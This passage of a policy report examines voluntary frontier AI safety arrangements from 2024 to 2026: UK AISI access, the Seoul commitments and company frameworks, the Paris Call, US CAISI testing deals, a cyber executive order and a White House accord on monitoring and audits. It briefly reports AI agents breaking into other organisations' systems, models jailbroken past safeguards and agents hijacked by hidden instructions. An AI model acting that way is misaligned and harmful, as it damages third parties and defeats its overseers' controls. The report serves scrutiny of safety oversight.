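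These results count against the most pessimistic view of the voluntary system. Companies did give access, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. A developer can fix such flaws without a regulator ordering it to. But the objection about blocking releases still stands. OpenAI decided for itself when to release Astra and to whom, and the public learned of the simulated attacks more than three weeks after the release began.

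Coverage also remained uneven. The best-documented tests before release concern OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind had given access from early on. Much less public evidence exists about the other companies at Bletchley. Because UK AISI does not have to publish every test, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta, xAI or Mistral took part or refused. Chinese developers, which the statement never covered, now release many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anyone can also test these models after release, but by then they cannot be recalled.

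### The American interruption of 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to UK AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

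Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

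UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He stressed that the institute had tested Astra and that its relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". That aim is narrower than testing every frontier model because, like the White House's July 2023 wording, it would leave out a model that only brought its developer level with a rival.

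The White House reinstated UK access to new models in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, roughly the time between the two newspaper reports. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks. On 12 October the government announced that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation" of models, without naming them.

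The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned in 2024 that companies might refuse access. In this case the US government intervened, and British legislation probably would not have solved the problem. A law that made access a condition of selling a model in the UK would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model there. A broader law could make access a condition of doing any business in the country. Anthropic would then have had to choose between obeying British law and following a request from the White House, and the UK would have had to decide whether to shut out a leading developer over a single model. A legal power might still have strengthened the UK's position in the negotiations, and it would work better against a company that refused access by its own choice.

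### The bill that has not arrived

British governments of both main parties have proposed binding rules. Sunak's government spoke in 2024 of "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier developers. Labour won the election that July after promising to regulate the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The new government was drafting a bill by September, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). Press reports suggested the bill would make the companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn UK AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

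This binding version would also have left out smaller developers. The Tony Blair Institute, writing with people from industry, universities and civil society, advised the government to begin with well-resourced developers of highly capable systems and to exempt "low-resource" AI development. Its reasons, limited government resources and the burden on small innovators, resembled those of Ball and Ramakrishnan. It wanted technical bodies or regulators to set the threshold so that Parliament would not have to amend the law whenever models changed. It also thought that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because companies might then trust it less and be less willing to cooperate with its research.

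Two years later the UK still had no such law. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. The main purpose is to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and the announcement does not propose a power to make developers hand over their models. Later that month the government promised UK AISI a further £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The money will pay for more testing, but the funding does not require companies to take part.

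In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and to halt their release. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the evidence as showing that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

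The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a regulator separate from UK AISI, with powers to require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence. This would address most of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaints and follow the Tony Blair Institute's advice not to make UK AISI a regulator. The committee recognises that most of the developers it has in mind are American or Chinese and beyond the UK's jurisdiction, and it is collecting evidence on a global convention.

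Prime Minister Andy Burnham seems to favour the international route. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to discuss frontier AI, and that he has acknowledged the existing approach may not always be sufficient. By the end of November 2026, his government had not put a frontier AI bill before Parliament, and UK AISI still depended on developers and the US government for access to unreleased American models.

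## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

Six months after the Bletchley Park summit, the UK and South Korea held a second AI summit, in Seoul. On its opening day, 21 May 2024, they announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Bletchley statement had left companies' obligations unclear, but each signatory now promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In it, the company would explain how it measures severe risks and what it will do when they pass a set level. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of GovAI predicted that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety.

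### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which contains eight numbered undertakings. The most important ones concern thresholds. Each company sets the threshold at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", explains how it chose that threshold, and gives examples of situations beyond it. It then assesses whether its models have crossed or are nearing a threshold, and continues to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can keep the risk below it, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

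The Seoul commitments include a promise to hold back a model, which neither the White House commitments nor the Bletchley statement did. The promise is weak because the company sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Its home government can advise on thresholds "as appropriate", and the company may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. A company that set its thresholds very high could keep the promise without ever having to withhold a model. The main constraint, in the last line of the text, is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a threshold that nobody can measure does not meet the commitment.

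The opening paragraph also lists "current best practices" on the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges. Companies that had never joined the White House commitments, including Mistral, xAI and Samsung, therefore agreed to a version of them.

### Which models count as frontier AI

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition includes models that only equal the best, so it is wider than the White House wording of July 2023, which covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. A signatory's models remain outside the commitments if they are slightly less capable than the leading ones. The phrase "the most advanced models" carries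 no date, so the threshold probably rises as the leading models improve.

As under the White House commitments, each company decides for itself whether its model meets the definition, so a company that wants to avoid the duties can judge its model to be slightly less capable than the most advanced ones.

It is less clear whether such a company could also skip the framework. The argument that it has no frontier models for a framework to govern is weak, because the signatories made no exception for companies that trail the leaders, and the UK government's press release said that all those without a framework would publish one. Some signatories may still have this argument in mind.

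### Who signed and who did not

The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included every company in the Bletchley statement. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline: Magic, an American start-up trying to automate coding and AI research; NVIDIA, the chip designer; and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Until then, Zhipu had been the only Chinese company on the list, MLex (2025) reported. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists no later additions.

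Nine of the 20 companies are headquartered outside the United States: three in China, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in France and Canada. No earlier agreement had such a wide geographic reach. The governments published no criterion for choosing the first 16 companies. The press release called them only the most significant AI companies in the world.

Several Chinese developers have not signed the commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba have neither signed nor published a framework. Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and the start-up Moonshot have not signed either. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) hoped that more Chinese companies would sign around the time of the Paris summit and help create a worldwide industry consensus. MiniMax and 01.AI did sign, but DeepSeek,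 whose new model had just alarmed American investors, did not.

DeepSeek had instead signed domestic safety commitments, along with 16 other Chinese companies. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of a state-backed research academy, released them in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) names Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and carry out safety research.

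According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, these commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. The two are close on testing and transparency, but AGORA's summary mentions no threshold of intolerable risk and no promise to withhold a model, which are the parts of the Seoul text that could cost a company most. There is little evidence that the signatories have followed through. A reader commented on the AI Frontiers article that DeepSeek and other major signatories had disclosed in July 2025 how they carried out the commitments, but even if that is right, the disclosures are the companies' own accounts.

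### Who published a framework

Only four companies had a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By March 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12, an increase that the deadline seems to have prompted. METR counted the same 12 in December 2025 and had added none by June 2026, and no later count seems to show a thirteenth.

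METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework. Two others, IBM and Samsung, published narrower documents. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without setting out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

| Home country | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published none |
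|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| France | | | Mistral |
| China | | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

At Seoul, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the French summit. Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff. Mistral is harder to excuse, since it was still building large models and the summit took place in its home city.

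Size explains part of this pattern. The six signatories with no framework are five young companies and a research institute, while every large, long-established company published at least something. But Magic and Cohere are also small, and both published. Magic probably did so before it signed, because only three of the four companies with frameworks in September 2024 could have been Seoul signatories, and METR lists Magic fourth. Writing a framework is not a great burden. Stelling and colleagues put all 12 at a little over 100 pages, so a typical one may be about ten pages long. Carrying it out takes far more resources, since it can involve specialist tests and tight security.

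Home country is a better predictor of which signatories published a framework. Nine of the 11 American signatories did, compared with none of the three Chinese ones and three of the other six. American companies had several examples to copy from close competitors, and Chinese companies had a domestic scheme to report to. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, and there is at least one rival explanation. 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute specialise in open models, and a company that publishes its weights might not want to specify in writing when it would withhold them. However, Meta published a framework in 2025 despite having the same reason to hesitate.

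The companies promised at Seoul to publish their frameworks. A company that has not published one has not kept that promise, but it may still have a policy. The EU and California now require some developers by law to have frameworks, and a developer that follows the EU's code submits its framework to regulators.

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, applied a stricter test than METR. It checked each component of the promise, while METR counted companies that had published a framework. The Midas Project released its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. According to its press release, carried by EIN Presswire (2025), most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. METR counts Meta and xAI among the 12, though xAI's document was only a draft until the company finalised it in August.

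### What the frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows which of the 12 frameworks include the main elements of the Seoul promise. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the same 12 frameworks for quality of risk management. The table combines both sets of findings.

| Company | Capability thresholds (METR) | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) | Score (Stelling and colleagues) |
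|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
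| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the 20 signatories had published frameworks with all three elements, the core of what they promised. The two small companies that published frameworks, Cohere and Magic, took quite different approaches. Cohere's framework has none of the three elements. It deals mostly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, and Cohere says it left out self-replication because research on its likelihood is still immature. Magic's framework is also short, but it sets thresholds for four dangers and includes conditions for halting development.

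Stelling and colleagues scored companies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for instance as a number of deaths for biological risks. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

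The median score was 18%. Many of the study's criteria go well beyond the Seoul commitments, so the score doesn't measure how much of its promise a company kept. For instance, the study gives credit for appointing an executive risk officer, which no company promised at Seoul. The researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

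Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, one of the weakest areas and one that matters a great deal to the Seoul promise. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities instead, as nine of them do, so a company can score low here without breaking the promise. But without a clear risk tolerance, it is hard for outsiders to tell when a company ought to stop. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If one developer releases a dangerous model, the others could treat a similar release as adding little risk, and standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

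The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Like Wang and colleagues, they scored documents, so a careless company that writes well can score higher than it deserves. Google DeepMind scores slightly below Meta, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety work, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and an organisation is likely to favour its own idea of good practice. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

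xAI shows how little a threshold may bind the company that sets it. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and tests, although it had committed to share its evaluation results. A draft is not a firm commitment, and xAI may have had technical reasons for the change. Still, the Seoul text requires companies to explain such changes publicly, and the study found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear justification.

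### The Paris Call of November 2026

France issued a declaration on 9 November 2026, published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) attributes this list to the Canadian prime minister's office and adds four civil-society organisations, including SaferAI. Global News also counted Japan as an endorser. Japan took part in the meeting that produced the declaration but is not on the list.

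Only five of the ten companies that signed the declaration had also signed at Seoul. The other five are mostly smaller than the frontier developers and do different work. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Synthesia makes AI video, and Hugging Face hosts models that other people have built. The declaration remains open to others, but so far it has attracted small companies while missing some large ones. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. Neither did Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. The British prime minister and the US treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but neither country is on the list of signatories.

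The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul commitments mainly on outside scrutiny. At Seoul, companies agreed to consider independent evaluations "as appropriate". In Paris, developers of advanced models committed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, to report known risks publicly and to build mechanisms for shutting their systems down. Governments and companies plan to agree on a common way of evaluating models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. This could fix the problem that each company wrote its Seoul framework in its own terms. The signatories also want early warnings of serious incidents, including cases where people lose control of a system.

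Unlike the Seoul commitments, the declaration includes promises by governments. They intend to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. ABC Color's detailed account of the declaration doesn't mention any promise like the one companies made in Seoul to withhold a model if they cannot keep its risks below a threshold.

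The declaration is not binding, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The list of signatories partly supports that worry. Mistral has now signed a second declaration without publishing the framework it promised in the first, while Google and Meta, which did publish theirs, have not signed the new one.

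## US agreements with named companies, from the 2024 testing deals to the 2026 accord

The United States did not sign the Paris Call. Since 2024 it has made its own agreements with named companies, first on testing and then, in September 2026, on how developers should supervise themselves. All of these companies are American or American-owned.

### The first two testing agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies. The memoranda gave it access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements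 to them.

Access after release lets testers examine the version people actually use, and return to it when someone discovers a new way around its safeguards.

The institute's joint tests with the UK produced two detailed reports in 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Both covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The Claude report also covered safeguards, which the American testers bypassed in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks. The Claude report appeared about four weeks after the model went on sale, and the o1 report about two weeks after, so the public could not use either to judge whether the release was wise.

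The testing has led to at least one documented fix. In 2025 government testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

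The institute and the companies have not published the memoranda, so outsiders do not know how long testers get with a model, what happens if a test goes badly, or what makes a new model "major". A developer could reasonably decide that a cheaper version of its flagship is not major, and it might decide the same about an update that makes an existing model much better at hacking.

### Private agreements and public pledges

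A one-to-one agreement can be more specific than a public pledge. The White House commitments of 2023 had to suit 16 very different companies, so their wording was loose. Two parties can settle practical matters such as who may handle the model and how testers report a flaw. They can also agree to confidentiality, which a developer would probably insist on before handing over a model its competitors have not seen.

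But this secrecy makes the agreement hard to check. Wang and colleagues could turn the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions because the text is public, but outsiders can't do the same with the memoranda. If OpenAI gave the institute a model for two days when the agreement called for two weeks, only the two parties would know, and both might prefer not to disclose it.

A developer also cannot join another developer's agreement. It must negotiate its own with an office that has a limited number of testers and has published no criteria for choosing partners, so a small laboratory that asks for testing might never get an answer.

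### Renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

The programme continued after the change of president. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones.

MeriTalk reports that CAISI then renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The public cannot compare the old and new terms, so it is unclear whether the companies' duties grew or shrank. The stated purpose did change, as the agreements now also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

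On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that the developers had still not released. That figure includes tests both before and after release, and NIST does not break it down by company or by type of danger. CAISI has published detailed results for only a small share of the evaluations.

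Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, much as OpenAI did when UK AISI tested Astra. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part. CAISI's access is far deeper than UK AISI's was in early 2024.

### Developers without an agreement

In 2024, Nick Clegg of Meta explained the company's distance from UK AISI by pointing to Meta's relationship with the American institute. In 2026, Meta was the only major US developer with no agreement to share its models with the American government, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. Officials had been pressing the company by email, and Meta replied in June 2026 that it was "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon. Neither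 side seems to have announced an agreement by early December.

Whether Meta was the only major developer without an agreement depends on which companies count as major. CAISI does not appear to have announced an agreement with Amazon or Nvidia, which both train their own models, or with newer laboratories such as Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. A company may still share models with the government without a public agreement. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* describes the other large developers as having shared theirs on their own for months.

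The government also had stronger means of pressure than email. In mid-June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by blocking access for everyone. The government also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). A company deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" review would know about both cases. Still, Meta held out for at least seven weeks after three of its rivals had signed, so companies could evidently resist the pressure.

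### Testing Chinese models without consent

CAISI can download open-weight models, so it does not need an agreement to test them. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It ran the models on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those built on American frontier models.

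These tests cover developers that would probably never sign an agreement with the US government, and they can warn businesses that are considering a model. They cannot keep a dangerous model off the market, because they come after release. CAISI also sees only what the developer chose to publish, which may not include the training data or any stronger models it has kept private.

CAISI is not neutral either, because its job includes assessing how American AI compares with foreign rivals. Its DeepSeek figures may still be right, and other researchers can check them by downloading the same weights, but they cannot check CAISI's tests of unreleased American models.

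### The voluntary cyber evaluations

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created another route to government testing, this time led by security agencies. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials that spring. The White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited technology executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing after an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose own companies develop frontier models. Trump said he did not want the country to lose its lead over China because of a regulatory "blocker".

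*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up the process. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) decides using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

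The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than the public release that news reports often cite. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered a single day would still be within the terms. Earlier drafts had a 90-day window, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), which also notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. That choice matters because partners with early access to a model that finds security flaws can repair their own systems before others do.

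This threshold measures cyber capability, so it could cover a small but capable model that a compute threshold would miss. Because the tests are secret, it is hard for developers to design a model to fall just below the threshold, but they also cannot calculate whether a model is covered and must ask. A developer that never asks can release its model without any review, since the order forbids officials to use it to require a licence or approval.

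Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much machinery it creates. It also describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release, which overlooks CAISI's work. The order's testing programme may compete with CAISI's. The order gives the NSA the decisive role and the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, only a consulting one. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of any cyber testing.

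On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final and would measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. The administration had invited at least Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to discuss them the next day. Officials had these companies in mind, but the order does not limit the framework to them or to American companies. The White House did not explain exactly what the tests measured, how it would report results or whether it would publish any. It does not seem to have released the framework or a list of participants since, so outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has used the framework.

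### The accord of 29 September 2026

By the end of that summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, and some of the developers' leaders were calling for a slower pace. Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September, and afterwards he and six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration prefers for AI. ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

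Each company agreed to adopt four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe them in much the same way:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
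- **Internal verification.** A team inside the company checks that the controls and monitoring work, and fixes problems.
- **An outside auditor.** An independent firm assesses whether they work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers the training period, which most earlier agreements did not cover. That summer's break-ins had shown that a model can do harm before it is released, and a promise about testing before release does not address that harm. The accord's use of an outside auditor is also new.

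The auditor checks only whether a company's controls operate properly, and the company decides what those controls are. Suppose a developer installs an alarm that sounds when a model in training contacts an outside server, but lets the model keep running until someone checks the alarm the next morning. An auditor could confirm that the alarm works every time, but whether a night's delay is acceptable depends on the standards, which the companies write themselves.

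Neither law firm's account mentions a level of risk at which a company must stop, although all six signatories had agreed to such a limit under the Seoul commitments. The accounts also don't mention publishing the auditors' reports or giving a model to the government.

### No penalty and six signatures

The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text states that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law, but it does not ask Congress to do so now. Congress has passed none of the bills that would require similar audits. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the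 risks.

Baker Botts also report criticism that the controls are unclear and do not appear to reach the wider industry. Crowell & Moring note that the accord purports to represent everyone "training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but a great many deploy them, and only six companies have signed. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon probably matters more than that of small developers, because both have signed earlier safety agreements and have far more money than most laboratories.

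| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | Reported invitation to the August 2026 cyber talks | Signed the September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Yes |
| Google | May 2026 (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | May 2026 | Not named | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not named | No |
| Meta | None announced | Yes | Yes |
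| Nvidia | None announced | Not named | Yes |
| Amazon | None announced | Not named | No |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear in all three columns, and Amazon appears in none. The government has not explained the differences. Each arrangement came from a different office with its own list of companies, so a developer can let the government test its unreleased models without promising an outside audit, or promise an audit without agreeing to the tests.

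Supporters of the accord can reasonably argue that it was faster than legislation. The companies signed on the day they met the President, and they later agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits of large developers, but those audits will not start until 2028, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. A voluntary agreement is also easier to change than a statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had helped make the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and a statute based on that report might have become obsolete too. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

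Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged the commitment a positive step in many ways, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He was writing for the Cato Institute, which generally prefers self-regulation to statute.

The agreement's flexibility creates a legal risk. The signatories promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", and Crowell & Moring warn that meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Huang's remark after the signing that developers were "moving together as one" may weaken the companies' defence.

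### The first deadlines

The accord had no public timetable until 3 December 2026, when administration officials met the signatories to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

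These dates improve on the 2023 commitments, which had none. In January, outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, if it makes the appointment public. Oddly, though, companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, so the first auditors may start with little to measure against.

The statement lists the same six companies that signed in September, with xAI under the name of its parent, SpaceX. No other company seems to have joined. The White House has not announced a way for others to join, so it is unclear whether Microsoft or a smaller laboratory could sign.

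The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created in October, took part in the December meeting. It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation, around the beginning of February. The last of the accord's deadlines falls just before then, so the report could include the first official judgement of whether the companies met them.

### How the FTC could make a promise enforceable

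The Federal Trade Commission had meanwhile opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts says it concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives. The investigation followed the summer's break-ins. There is no public sign that it concerns the accord, but the law it relies on could also apply to the accord.

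A statement is deceptive under that law if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. The accord refers to developing technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", which would make it harder for a signatory to argue that customers were never meant to rely on it.

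The December milestones are also easier to check than the vague promises of 2023. A company that announced an independent auditor was monitoring its models when it had hired nobody would be making a false statement of fact. A company that missed the deadline and admitted it would be much safer, because the offence is misleading people, not breaking the accord.

Although the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, it can obtain an order that forbids the conduct and often requires regular outside assessments, commonly for 20 years. A company that violates the order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Such an order can therefore turn a voluntary promise into a binding duty, but only for the company the FTC pursued.

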